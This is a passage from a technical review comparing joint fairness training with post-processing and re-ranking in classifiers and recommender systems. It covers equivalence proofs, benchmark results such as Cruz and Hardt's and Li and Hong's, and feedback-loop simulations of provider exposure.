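For generalised linear models, this can give exactly the same result as joint training. These models, which include linear and logistic regression, pass a learned weighted sum of the features through a fixed function. Ţifrea and colleagues also assume that the loss has a standard convex form and that the base model minimises it. The corrected model must belong to the same family as the base model, and the data for both terms must come from the same distribution. The distance must be the Bregman divergence that matches the loss, which for squared error is the squared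 difference between the two models' outputs.

Under these assumptions, the joint objective and the correction's objective differ only by a constant, so the same solutions minimize both for every λ and every fairness penalty. The two methods therefore have the same accuracy-fairness frontier.

The smallest possible example has two recorded outcomes, 2 and 4, and a model that predicts one number θ for both. Suppose fairness favours a prediction of 1, with a penalty of λ(θ − 1)². Joint training minimises the average squared error plus the penalty:

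½[(θ − 2)² + (θ − 4)²] + λ(θ − 1)² = (θ − 3)² + 1 + λ(θ − 1)²

The other method first trains the base model without the penalty, which gives θ = 3, the average of the outcomes. It then minimises the squared distance from 3 plus the penalty:

(θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1)²

The two expressions differ by 1 whatever the value of θ. Setting the derivative of either to zero gives

θ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, both methods predict 2, a correction of −1 to the base model. With λ = 3, both predict 1.5.

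The correction doesn't need the original outcomes because the base model's prediction of 3 summarises them. Outcomes of 0 and 6 would give the same θ, with a constant of 9 instead of 1.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks. It also doesn't cover the simple embedding model, because that model multiplies two sets of learned numbers. In such models, distance from the base model is not an exact substitute for the prediction loss. For example, if the base model underrates a newcomer's song, raising the score to the right value moves it as far from the base model as lowering it by the same amount.

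For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Ţifrea and colleagues converted joint methods for three definitions of fairness and compared each original with its FRAPPÉ version. The neural networks had three layers, while T was only a linear model. Each original and its FRAPPÉ version had similar frontiers on all the datasets tested. On Adult, a standard benchmark, tracing the whole frontier took 85 minutes with one joint method and 113 with another. Their FRAPPÉ versions took 12 and 15 minutes, including training the base model.

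FRAPPÉ did better than its joint counterpart when few cases had group labels. The joint method overfitted its fairness term to the few labelled cases. Stopping the training early prevented this but made the predictions less accurate, and the method then struggled to beat a crude baseline that keeps the base model's decision with some probability and otherwise gives the more favourable one. FRAPPÉ was equally fair with a lower error, because the base model had already learned from all the data. Ţifrea and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept on a single dataset, but it weakens the argument that joint training is the better choice when group labels are scarce, which was one of the attractions of the method at Google.

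FRAPPÉ could also reduce violations of equalised odds by a further 32% to 53%, depending on the dataset, compared with FairProjection, a strong earlier correction that applies a separate transformation to each group's scores. Prediction error increased by no more than 2%. FRAPPÉ's correction uses other features as well as the base scores, and these could not have helped if the scores had been exact. The improvement therefore suggests that the scores left out useful information, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

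### Testing the theory on 11,000 models

The counterexamples show that joint training *can* win by a large margin, but not how often it does. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt co-invented the correction they defend, but their code and detailed results are public.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. First, they compared methods with different base models, so a joint method may have performed better only because it started from a better model. Second, they compared methods at different degrees of fairness. Researchers usually applied the correction until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, while joint methods made them only roughly equal, which reduces accuracy less.

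They fixed the second error with a linear programme that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap in error rates. They fixed the first with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds for accuracy alone. Suppose an ordinary model is 83% accurate but unfair, and a jointly trained model is 80% accurate and fairer, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the jointly trained model to 81%, its underlying scores are still less accurate than the ordinary model's. Correcting the ordinary model should then match or beat the jointly trained model's accuracy at the same level of fairness.

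Cruz and Hardt ran their tests on five datasets from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each, and on a smaller health survey. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance, with race as the protected attribute in the census data. They combined four types of model with five fairness methods, some of which changed the data and others the training. Including the ordinary models, this made 20 combinations. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per task. Repeating the census tasks with two racial groups instead of four brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

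In each scenario, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing was corrected to every level of fairness. It matched or beat all 1,000 models at each level, within the margin of error. The correction was quick, while one of the joint methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

On three of the five census datasets in the study, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. That method was joint training on one dataset and a method that changes the data on the other two. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation these methods use may have improved the scores, and they cite other work in which fairness constraints made models generalise better. The study strongly supports correcting the best available scores at the end, however those scores were trained.

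The result is also limited to equalised odds on tabular data, where each row describes one person by the same features, such as age and education. Cruz and Hardt think methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably come close to exact probabilities on such data. That would explain why Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not appear. The study didn't test images or text, and a recommender's data resemble a census table even less. For example, a newcomer's song may have a dozen plays, most of them from listeners who rarely play anything similar.

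### From yes-or-no decisions to rankings

Part of the theory applies directly to rankings. The linear programme in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* finds the most useful list, or mix of lists, that satisfies an exposure constraint. If the programme is given the true relevance of every item, joint training can't do better, because the programme's options include every ranking that meets the constraint and that a jointly trained model could produce from the same information. This assumes that a list's value is the position-weighted sum of its items' relevances. If the constraint applies to total exposure across users, the programme also has to optimise all their lists together.

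As in classification, the result depends on conditions that recommenders often violate.

| Condition | Why the theory needs it | In recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | The correction relies on them to choose within each group | Often violated, especially for new or rarely shown items |
| Group information | Thresholds and quotas differ by group | Usually met for providers, often violated for demographic groups |
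| A complete candidate set | The best fair rule may select any item | Violated |
| A fixed data distribution | The proofs compare both methods on the same data | Violated |

**Accurate scores.** Predictions can be right on average but inaccurate for individuals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official's algorithm gives black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. These scores are calibrated, because the defendants with each score reoffend at the predicted rate. Yet if the official detains everyone who scores above 30%, only black defendants are detained. A recommender could do something similar by accident if it gave every newcomer's song the average score for newcomers.

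Many recommenders also don't produce probabilities. If a model is trained only to score the chosen item in each pair above the other, its training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of a listener's scores would leave the loss unchanged. In the five-song example, artist A's songs average 0.8 and artist B's average 0.45. Under a rule that gives exposure in proportion to average score, B's share of exposure would be 27.3%. Adding 1 to every score would raise that share to 34.9%, although the model's ranking would be the same. Before using such a rule, the service would have to convert the scores into probabilities, for example by comparing them with actual plays.

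When the scores are inaccurate, joint training has room to do better, but only if the data contain what the scores lack.

**Group information.** A music service knows the artist of every song, so it can apply a threshold or a quota to each artist, or to groups based on popularity. Demographic groups are harder because a service may have labels for only a few artists, or only labels randomly altered to protect privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that applying the usual correction to altered labels doesn't guarantee fairness between the true groups. It instead estimates the base model's error rates for the true groups and builds the correction from those estimates.

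Small groups also make unfairness hard to detect, whichever method a service uses. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are enough to tell a fair classifier from an unfair one. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 0.1% of the data, the formula gives about ten million examples for detecting a gap of ten percentage points in error rates between groups with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, not the minimum.

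**A complete candidate set.** Neither a re-ranker nor a jointly trained ranking model can recommend items that the retrieval stage left out. When candidates are missing, joint training therefore has an advantage only if the service also trains the retrieval stage for the new goal.

The proofs assume a fixed data distribution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of decisions. Tang and Zhang also exclude the future influence of predictions, and Ţifrea and colleagues leave differences between the distributions of their two datasets to later work. Even if re-ranking and joint training gave identical lists on the first day, the proofs would not guarantee that the lists stay identical once the feedback loop has changed the training data.

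Recommenders violate several of these conditions, so the equivalence results and the counterexamples cannot show which method is more accurate on a given service. Accuracy has to be measured there, and comparisons of ranking methods can repeat both errors that Cruz and Hardt corrected. A re-ranker that guarantees newcomers 30% of the exposure will look inaccurate beside a joint method that gives them 20%. A joint method with a larger model will look better than a re-ranker attached to a smaller one.

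## Measured accuracy costs of the two approaches

Researchers disagree about which approach loses less accuracy. Pitoura and colleagues expect joint training to give the better balance, and warn that re-ranking can reduce accuracy unpredictably because it treats the trained model as a black box. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FairDiverse*, write that researchers typically consider re-ranking the most effective approach, although errors from earlier stages often affect it. Neither paper cites a comparison to support its claim. Pitoura and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had evaluated all the methods together and that it was too early to tell which works best.

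### Eight methods on the same data

Li and Hong tested PFA, their adapter for a frozen recommender, against four joint methods and four re-rankers. The joint methods are Multi-FR, Ada2Fair, FairDual and SDRO, which trains the model to do well for the groups it serves worst. The re-rankers are FairRec, CPFair and two that borrow ideas from economics, TaxRank (taxation) and ElasticRank (elasticity).

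The researchers used two Amazon datasets, Beauty and Movies & TV, and the beer ratings from RateBeer. They trained on 70% of each user's interactions, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 20%, with lists of 20 items. The main base model was matrix factorisation, the simple kind that multiplies a user's embedding by an item's. These are the results for Amazon Beauty, averaged over three runs:

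| Method | Approach | NDCG | NDCG lost | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 0.1000 | | 0.7260 |
| SDRO | Joint | 0.0935 | 6.5% | 0.6305 |
| FairDual | Joint | 0.0934 | 6.6% | 0.6457 |
| Multi-FR | Joint | 0.0912 | 8.8% | 0.6641 |
| Ada2Fair | Joint | 0.0872 | 12.8% | 0.6426 |
| CPFair | Re-ranking | 0.0932 | 6.8% | 0.6426 |
| ElasticRank | Re-ranking | 0.0885 | 11.5% | 0.6420 |
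| TaxRank | Re-ranking | 0.0855 | 14.5% | 0.6542 |
| FairRec | Re-ranking | 0.0852 | 14.8% | 0.6861 |
| PFA | Re-ranking | 0.0943 | 5.7% | 0.6282 |

CPFair, a re-ranker, and Ada2Fair, a joint method, have the same Gini index, so their accuracy can be compared directly. CPFair loses about half as much NDCG as Ada2Fair. But SDRO, another joint method, has a better Gini index and a better NDCG than both of them, and than every other method in the table except PFA.

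Neither approach wins consistently across the other datasets and base models either. On Amazon Beauty, Li and Hong also tried LightGCN and SGL, two models that build embeddings from the network of users and the items they chose. For each setting, the next table compares the joint method and the re-ranker with the closest Gini indices, leaving out PFA.

| Data and base model | Joint method: NDCG (Gini) | Re-ranker: NDCG (Gini) | More accurate |
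|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, matrix factorisation | Ada2Fair: 0.0872 (0.6426) | CPFair: 0.0932 (0.6426) | Re-ranker, by 6.9% |
| Movies & TV, matrix factorisation | FairDual: 0.0969 (0.6519) | TaxRank: 0.0965 (0.6518) | Joint method, by 0.4% |
| RateBeer, matrix factorisation | Multi-FR: 0.3822 (0.8737) | CPFair: 0.3909 (0.8732) | Re-ranker, by 2.3% |
| Beauty, LightGCN | FairDual: 0.1150 (0.6875) | ElasticRank: 0.1020 (0.6871) | Joint method, by 12.7% |
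| Beauty, SGL | FairDual: 0.1439 (0.6577) | CPFair: 0.1344 (0.6562) | Joint method, by 7.1% |

Across the five settings, ten pairs of a joint method and a re-ranker have Gini indices within 0.0015 of each other. The joint method is more accurate in six pairs and the re-ranker in four. Three of the re-rankers' four wins are over Ada2Fair, and four of the joint methods' six wins are over TaxRank, so the six-to-four split depends mostly on which algorithms happen to reach the same level of fairness. An operator who used this evidence to choose an approach, then picked a poor algorithm within it, could easily lose twice as much accuracy as necessary.

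The loss also depends on the data. On RateBeer, where the base model gives nearly all exposure to a few brewers, the methods that finished in time, excluding PFA, lost between 16% and 27% of NDCG.

### How far to trust PFA's lead

PFA has the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini index among the fairness methods in all five settings. If this result holds up, a re-ranker can match or beat joint training without changing the base model. But Li and Hong designed PFA and ran the tests themselves, and the tests used recorded interactions instead of live users.

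The measures also favour PFA because its training objective includes NDCG and a target for spreading exposure, while several of its competitors were designed for other goals. FairRec, for example, guarantees each provider a minimum amount of exposure, and FairDual protects the worst-off group. FairDual beats PFA on both Amazon datasets with matrix factorisation when accuracy is measured by mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how high the first correct item appears in each list. On Beauty, PFA's NDCG is less than 1% higher than SDRO's, and the published table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

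PFA's accuracy loss ranges from 4.0% with LightGCN on Beauty to 13.5% on RateBeer. Li and Hong describe this loss as negligible, but a commercial service might not.

One of their side experiments suggests that the first improvements in fairness can reduce accuracy much less than later ones. Besides the default adapter, which has 2,113 parameters, they tried a single-layer one with 65 parameters. On Beauty, the smaller adapter reduced the Gini index from 0.7260 to 0.6585 and lowered NDCG by only 0.4%. The default adapter reduced the index by a further 0.03, but NDCG fell by another 5.3% of the base model's value.

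Li and Hong conclude that the small adapter lacks the capacity to make effective corrections, but it is still fairer and more accurate than Multi-FR and FairRec in the same setting. The adapter is a single linear layer that computes one number from the user's embedding and another from the item's, then adds them. The user's number is the same for every item on that user's list, so it can't change the order. In effect, the adapter gives each item a bonus that is the same for all users. A service that wants only a moderate change may therefore need neither a personalised correction nor a retrained model.

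### Older and broader comparisons

In *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019) compared the two approaches at equal losses of NDCG. Their re-ranker takes 100 items from a base model and builds a list of ten, giving less popular items a bonus that depends on how often the user has chosen such items before. The joint method, which the same researchers published in 2017, adds a term for less popular items to the training objective.

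At most levels of accuracy loss, the re-ranker recommended many more of the less popular items than the jointly trained model did. The difference between datasets was even larger. On Epinions, a product review site, the re-ranker lost about 10% of NDCG when it recommended roughly 15% of the less popular items. On MovieLens film ratings, it covered at least that share while losing 0.2%. Abdollahpouri and colleagues attribute this to the sparser Epinions data, which makes it harder to find even one less popular item that suits a given user.

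The result favours re-ranking, but it covers only one early joint method. In Li and Hong's tests, newer joint methods often beat newer re-rankers.

In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce 15 published methods for treating groups of users fairly. They could get only eight to work with reasonable effort, because the code for the others was missing or incomplete. They ran the eight on MovieLens and on Last.fm listening data, with users grouped by gender and by age.

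The methods did not consistently make recommendations less accurate, but only a few substantially reduced unfairness. These findings should be read together, because a method that changes few recommendations will lose little accuracy. Boratto and colleagues ran each method only on the base models its inventors used, so the study is better evidence about whether each method works than about which is best. The study concerns fairness to users, and the results may differ for providers.

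Researchers sometimes classify the same method differently. Boratto and colleagues treat adding fake users to the training data as post-processing, whereas Mansoury and colleagues treat it as a change to the data. The second label fits better because the model has to train on the altered data. A count of how often each approach performs better can therefore depend on how the researchers classified the methods.

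The FairDiverse toolkit, a newer attempt at standardisation, includes 28 fairness and diversity methods for search and recommendation. Its developers, Xu and colleagues, used video games from the Steam store to test how evenly the methods spread recommendations across game categories. In lists of ten, the Gini index (lower is more even) was between 0.67 and 0.75 for the joint methods and between 0.14 and 0.53 for the re-rankers. The developers write that re-rankers do better on fairness but often sacrifice accuracy.

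The joint methods and the re-rankers used different base models, which may explain some of the large gap in fairness between them. The tables don't include either base model without a fairness method, so it is impossible to tell how much. Every method also ran with the toolkit's default settings.

The accuracy figures are even less comparable. FairDual has an NDCG of 0.32 and CPFair one of 0.998, but the toolkit calculates the two differently. For joint methods, NDCG measures how well the list matches what users chose. For re-rankers, it measures how close the new list is to the base model's list. A re-ranker would therefore lose points for replacing a bad recommendation with one the user would love. Xu and colleagues note this difference in a footnote and say that comparing methods is not their goal.

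The toolkit's re-rankers can at least be compared, since they started from the same lists. CPFair kept 99.8% of the original ranking's quality with a Gini index of 0.44. P-MMF kept 96.9% at 0.28, and the most equal method kept 92.7% at 0.14. As with PFA's two adapters, the first improvements in equality reduced quality the least.

### Changing the data before re-ranking

All the re-rankers so far reordered the output of a model trained on unmodified data. Mansoury and colleagues tested changing the data before training. On sites where users give star ratings, they found that popular items receive more ratings overall and a disproportionate share of the high ratings, a combination they call multifactorial bias.

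One simulation changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating, while keeping the number of ratings for each item the same. Exposure became fairer, but measured accuracy fell. This showed that rating values contribute to unequal exposure, although no service would want to give its users' favourite films the lowest rating.

Their practical method replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item:

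percentile = 100 × position / (number of ratings + 1)

where position is the rating's place when the item's ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Tied ratings all take the last of their places. Suppose a famous film has 60 ratings of five stars, 30 of four and nine of three. A four-star rating then becomes 100 × 39/100 = 39, because most viewers liked the film more. Suppose a lesser-known film has one rating of five stars, two of four, three of three and three of two. A four-star rating for this film becomes 100 × 8/10 = 80. The model learns that the second viewer's four stars are a stronger sign of enthusiasm.

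Mansoury and colleagues trained six types of model on ratings and on percentiles, using data on books, films, local businesses and restaurants. Training on percentiles made exposure fairer in nearly every case. It also made recommendations more accurate for four of the six models on the book data. In other cases, accuracy fell as exposure became fairer. For one model on the film data, NDCG fell by 7.6% while equality of exposure, measured as 1 minus the Gini index, rose by 76%.

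The researchers then added re-rankers, which chose ten items from an initial list of 20, 50 or 100. When one re-ranker, FairMatch, started from 100 films chosen by a model trained on ratings, NDCG was 0.068 and 25.3% of all films appeared in at least one user's list. When it started from 20 films chosen by a model trained on percentiles, NDCG was 0.11 and 33.5% of films appeared. The Gini index fell from 0.994 to 0.95, which still indicates extreme inequality.

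For another re-ranker, called Discrepancy Minimization, the paper reports how much the short lists with percentiles changed each result relative to the long lists with ratings:

| Data | NDCG | Share of items shown | Equality of exposure | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (Goodreads) | +58% | +31% | +20% | 73% |
| Films (MovieLens) | +80% | +36% | +84% | 72% |
| Local businesses (Google) | +208% | +7% | −12% | 78% |
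| Restaurants (Yelp) | +38% | +62% | +109% | 76% |

The comparison changes both the training data and the length of the initial list. Shorter lists keep recommendations more accurate because the re-ranker can't promote poor matches from far down the ranking, so part of the gain in NDCG comes from list length rather than percentiles. The gain in fairness is more convincing, since shorter lists normally make exposure less fair.

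The study shows that some of the accuracy lost in re-ranking comes from the base model's training data, and that a service may be able to recover it without a joint objective. The study didn't test any joint methods, so it can't show which approach is better. Pitoura and colleagues had suggested that a combination of approaches might work best.

However, percentiles aren't meaningful for a film with only two ratings, and a film that everybody rates three stars gets the same percentile from every viewer. Mansoury and colleagues avoided these problems in three of their four datasets by using only items with at least 10 or 20 ratings. The method also needs ratings, so it wouldn't help a music service that records only whether people played a song.

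### What spoils a comparison

Differences between base models can exceed differences between fairness methods. In Li and Hong's results on the Beauty data, every fairness method on SGL was both fairer and more accurate than plain matrix factorisation. Ada2Fair was the least accurate joint method on all three base models, yet its NDCG of 0.1087 on SGL was well above CPFair's 0.0932 on matrix factorisation. Anyone comparing only these two results would credit joint training with an advantage that came from the base model, since CPFair's NDCG on SGL was 0.1344.

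Comparing methods at different levels of fairness causes a similar error, which Cruz and Hardt corrected in their study of classifiers. PFA's small adapter looks much more accurate than the default one, but mainly because it does less to improve fairness. Researchers can avoid this error by tuning every method to the same accuracy before comparing fairness, or to the same fairness before comparing accuracy. *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020) compares four re-rankers this way, each tuned to a precision of about 0.21 on MovieLens. Li and Hong instead select the version of each method with the best trade-off on the tuning data, so most of their methods end up at different levels of fairness.

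Methods that match exactly on one fairness measure may still differ on another. Li and Hong also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of providers' exposure divided by the average. It squares each provider's distance from the average, so a few dominant brands raise it sharply. On Beauty with matrix factorisation, the base model's coefficient is 2.07. CPFair reduces it to 1.56 and TaxRank to 1.79. PFA and all four joint methods raise it above 2.1, so they make exposure less equal by this measure.

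At least one of the published figures also looks wrong. On RateBeer, ElasticRank has a Gini index of 0.88 and a coefficient of variation of 1.07. A Gini index can't be higher than the coefficient of variation divided by √3, which is 0.62 here, so the two numbers can't both come from the same distribution of exposure.

Tuning matters because most methods have settings that control how strongly they act. Li and Hong retuned the competing methods on their own data, which is better than using defaults, but researchers usually understand their own method best. Which joint method does better also depends on the set-up. On Li and Hong's Beauty data, SDRO is fairer and more accurate than FairDual with matrix factorisation, but FairDual is better on both measures with SGL. In the FairDiverse tables, which use default settings and different data, FairDual is better on both measures in lists of 10,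 but SDRO is fairer in lists of 20.

The hardest problem to fix is that the test data come from the old ranking. Suppose listeners would play either a hit or a newcomer's song half the times they see it. The old system showed the hit to 900 of 1,000 listeners and the newcomer's song to the other 100, so the log contains 450 plays of the hit and 50 of the newcomer's song. In a test on this log, a list that starts with the hit is counted as right for 450 listeners and one that starts with the newcomer's song for only 50, even though listeners would have liked both lists equally.

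This error affects both joint training and re-ranking, but not necessarily equally. Two methods can reach the same Gini index by promoting different items. A method that promotes obscure songs will look less accurate than one that promotes moderately popular songs, because fewer of the songs it promotes appear in the test data.

The measured change in accuracy can depend on the test set. *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (2020) tests a joint method that reduces the influence of popularity. On MovieLens, the method had lower NDCG than the original model on the ordinary test set, but it usually matched or exceeded the original's accuracy on a test set balanced for popularity.

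Researchers also tend to remove the items for which the choice of approach may matter most. Li and Hong dropped items with fewer than five interactions, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues dropped items and users with fewer than 20 ratings, which removed two thirds of the Epinions data. A base model learns least about items with few interactions, so the tests may underestimate how much joint training could help new items.

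A live experiment avoids the problem of old logs because it measures how people respond to the new lists. Google's joint objective and the re-rankers at LinkedIn and Pinterest all did well in live tests and lost little or no measurable engagement. But each company compared its new method with its existing system, not with the other approach, and the companies had different users, items and goals. To compare the approaches properly, a service would have to assign users at random to a jointly trained model or a re-ranker, with both tuned to give providers the same exposure.

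Most tests that follow users' responses over time concern joint training. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews 24 studies that used live experiments or simulated feedback loops to test ways of reducing bias. Seventeen changed how the model was trained, and three used post-processing.

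## What happens when the model is retrained on re-ranked results

A service that installs a re-ranker usually keeps retraining its base model, and the new training data record how users responded to the re-ranked lists. Retraining makes the re-ranker less necessary if users like the promoted items, but it can weaken the re-ranker's effect if users skip them.

### A boost and a floor over five rounds

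A constructed example shows how quickly these effects can build up. Suppose provider B's learned share, the share of exposure it would get from the base model's scores alone, starts at 30%. When the service shows B's items, users click them half as often as other providers' items. After each round, the service retrains the model on that round's clicks alone, and B's share of the clicks becomes its new learned share.

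The re-ranker multiplies B's odds by 1.5, where the odds are B's share divided by everyone else's. B starts with odds of 30/70, or 0.43, and the boost raises them to 0.64, or 39% of the exposure. Users click B's items half as often, so B's odds among the clicks are 0.32, or 24% of the clicks. Each round therefore multiplies the learned odds by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The table compares this boost with no re-ranking and with a floor that guarantees B 30% of the exposure.

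| Times retrained | No re-ranking: exposure | Boost: learned share | Boost: exposure | Floor: learned share | Floor: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 33% | 18% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 27% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 21% | 18% | 30% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% | 17% | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 9% | 13% | 18% | 30% |

With the boost, B's learned share falls to about 9% after five rounds, even though the re-ranker hasn't changed. The boost still helps, since B would have about 1% of the exposure without it, but an operator who compared B's exposure in the first and last rounds would conclude that the boost had stopped working.

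The floor holds B's exposure at 30%, but the model still learns a share of only 18% for B. If the service removed the floor, B's exposure would drop to 18% at once and keep falling.

Part of this decline is an error, even if users prefer the other providers. In every round, B's items are half as likely as the others to be clicked when shown. But the model learns from the number of clicks, which already reflects B's lower exposure, so it counts the same disadvantage again each time. A model that estimated clicks per showing would give the same one-to-two ratio in every round.

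If users click everyone's items equally often per showing, the floor gives B 30% of the exposure and therefore 30% of the clicks. The model learns that share from the clicks, so the floor is no longer needed. The fixed boost overshoots because it multiplies B's odds by 1.5 in every round, and after five rounds B's learned share is 76%. A boost of 1.5 holds B's share steady only if B's items get two thirds as many clicks per showing as the others.

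Real systems usually change more slowly, because they train on longer histories. Many also use features other than past clicks, such as a song's genre, which can keep a provider's scores from collapsing.

Joint training can produce the same decline. Suppose a fairness term in the objective gives B 1.5 times the odds that its clicks alone would support. B's exposure then falls from 39% to 13%, exactly as in the boost column, because users respond to a list the same way however it was produced.

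A different fairness term changes the result. If the objective penalises equally the squared distances of B's share from 30% and from its share of clicks, the trained share is halfway between the two, and B's exposure settles at about 21%. A re-ranker that set B's exposure halfway between the learned share and 30% would lead to the same level. In this example, the result depends on whether the rule multiplies B's odds or pulls its share towards a target, not on whether the rule is inside the model.

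The example leaves out the main advantage joint training might have. If training with the new goal produced better embeddings for B's items, the service could show those items to the people most likely to enjoy them. That would raise their click rate, and if it reached two thirds of the other items' rate, the decline would stop.

### When listeners play what the service promotes

The most encouraging evidence comes from music. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine artists, seven of them men. All nine agreed that recommenders should promote music by women, and some wanted the change to be gradual so that listeners would not resent it.

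The researchers then tested a common recommender, based on matrix factorisation, on listening records from the music site Last.fm. Women made up about the same share of the artists it recommended (25.4%) as of those in users' listening histories (25.3%), but it tended to rank them lower than men. On average, 6.8 artists appeared above the first woman in a list and only 0.6 above the first man. If the lists had been in random order, an average of 3.3 artists would have appeared above the first woman.

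Their re-ranker moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places. In the simulation, each user played the top ten artists on the re-ranked list, and the researchers added those plays to the data and retrained the model. They repeated this 20 times. Larger shifts gave women more balanced exposure. According to *Break the Loop*, a summary from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, where two of the researchers worked, the recommender eventually started to learn from the change in listening, which means the re-ranker made the underlying model fairer.

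But the simulated users played everything in the top ten, so they never skipped a promoted artist. This is the equal-click case in the constructed example. The study shows that a base model can learn a re-ranker's goal when listeners play the promoted artists, but not whether real listeners would do so.

Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It’s Not You, It’s Me*, tested the assumption about listeners with 78,021 users and 187,471 artists, about 22% of them women. They simulated four kinds of listener:

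- one who plays all ten recommended artists;
- one who plays each with a probability of 50%;
- one who goes down the list, plays each artist with a probability of 50%, and has a 30% chance of stopping after each one;
- one who does the same but is 10% more likely to play men.

They combined these listeners with two base models and several re-rankers, and retrained the models five times. The choice of re-ranker affected women's exposure much more than the type of listener did, and exposure changed little over time. Moving all men down seven places improved women's overall exposure the most.

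FA\*IR, the re-ranker with a statistical test for minimum representation, improved it the least, even with a target of 50%. Moving a single woman to the top of each list worked better, probably because FA\*IR's test is lenient on short lists. At a significance level of 0.1, a 50% target requires only three protected artists in the first ten places.

The study is reassuring about mild bias but doesn't test strong bias. Its listeners are 10% more likely to play male artists, which a boost of only 1.1 would offset, whereas users in the constructed example click B's items half as often. The simulation also added new plays to listening records from 2013 to 2020, and the old data may have kept the models from changing much in five rounds. Ferraro and colleagues plan to test more heavily biased listeners.

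The same paper also cites evidence from real listeners. In a 2020 field study at Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues, raising the share of tracks by women in recommendations led to a continuing rise in the share that users chose for themselves. This suggests that promotion can change what people listen to, but the study did not follow how those choices affected later recommendations, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

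### Items that the log counts as disliked

Erosion can also happen when users would like the promoted items. In *LTP-MMF*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2023) trace it to how models treat items that users never saw. Recommenders often train on these as negative examples, as if the user had rejected them. Suppose a service shows a newcomer's song to ten of 1,000 listeners and five of them play it. Its play rate is 50%, but a model that counts the other 990 listeners as uninterested would estimate 0.5%. The low estimate then keeps the song off most lists, so the next log again contains few plays of it.

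Xu and colleagues first simulated 512 users over 100 rounds of recommendations, updating the estimates of users' preferences after each round. The re-ranker always found the best possible trade-off between those estimates and the exposure of the worst-off provider. Unfairness still grew over the rounds, and the length of the lists strongly affected the result. Short lists leave more items unseen, so more items count as disliked.

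This is the clearest demonstration of erosion among these studies, because the re-ranker itself was as good as it could be. However, its objective only weighed fairness against clicks. As the estimated appeal of a provider's items falls, showing them appears to lose more clicks, so the best trade-off includes fewer of them. A guaranteed minimum exposure would have kept exposure up but would not have corrected the estimates.

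A provider's share can also shrink without a re-ranker. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated the feedback loop for several music recommenders and found that most of them reduced the proportion of local artists they recommended. In the long term, the under-representation of local music most affected users in less represented countries, such as Finland. An operator who sees a group's exposure fall after installing a re-ranker therefore needs to know how far it would have fallen without it. In the constructed example, B's exposure fell from 39% to 13% with the boost and from 30% to 1% without it.

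### Fair lists and unequal totals

A re-ranker can also meet its target in every round and still miss the operator's goal. Mansoury and Mobasher (2023), in *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation*, give an example with two groups of items and lists of four. Every list gives each group two places, so each round is fair to the groups, but over five rounds the same two items from each group take most of the places.

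The researchers then simulated 600 rounds with film ratings from MovieLens. In each round, a matrix factorisation model proposed 40 films to each user, and the re-ranker Discrepancy Minimization chose ten of them, with the goal of equal exposure for all the proposed films. The simulated users clicked some of the ten, and the model trained on the updated data.

In each round, the re-ranker showed a wider range of films than the base model alone, with only a slightly lower NDCG. But total exposure across all rounds was much less equal than under a version of the re-ranker that accounted for earlier rounds. Mansoury and Mobasher conclude that the original method fails in the long run because it has no record of past exposure.

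This problem differs from erosion, because the re-ranker's effect in each round did not disappear. Retraining may not have caused the problem, since a re-ranker that showed everyone the same ten films each day would produce unequal totals with a frozen model too. The simulated users also clicked based on position alone, with a probability of about 61% for the first film and less than 1% for the tenth. The simulation therefore can't show what happens when users dislike the promoted films.

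In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in suggestions of people to connect with. They simulated 1,000 members, 65% of them from a majority group, over 2,500 time steps. Majority members started with 30% more connections on average than minority members, and without a fairness rule the difference grew to 60% by the end.

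The researchers then added the equal-exposure constraint from Singh and Joachims's linear programme. The constraint reduced the majority's share of exposure from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the membership. The gap in network size kept growing, but more slowly. Minority members ended with an average of only 2.1 more connections than without the constraint.

Equal exposure did not produce equal growth for two reasons. Majority members were more likely to form a connection when the system suggested one. They also used the suggestions more often, because the simulation assumed that people with large networks are more active. A new connection enlarges the networks of both the person viewing the suggestions and the person suggested, but the constraint applied only to the people suggested.

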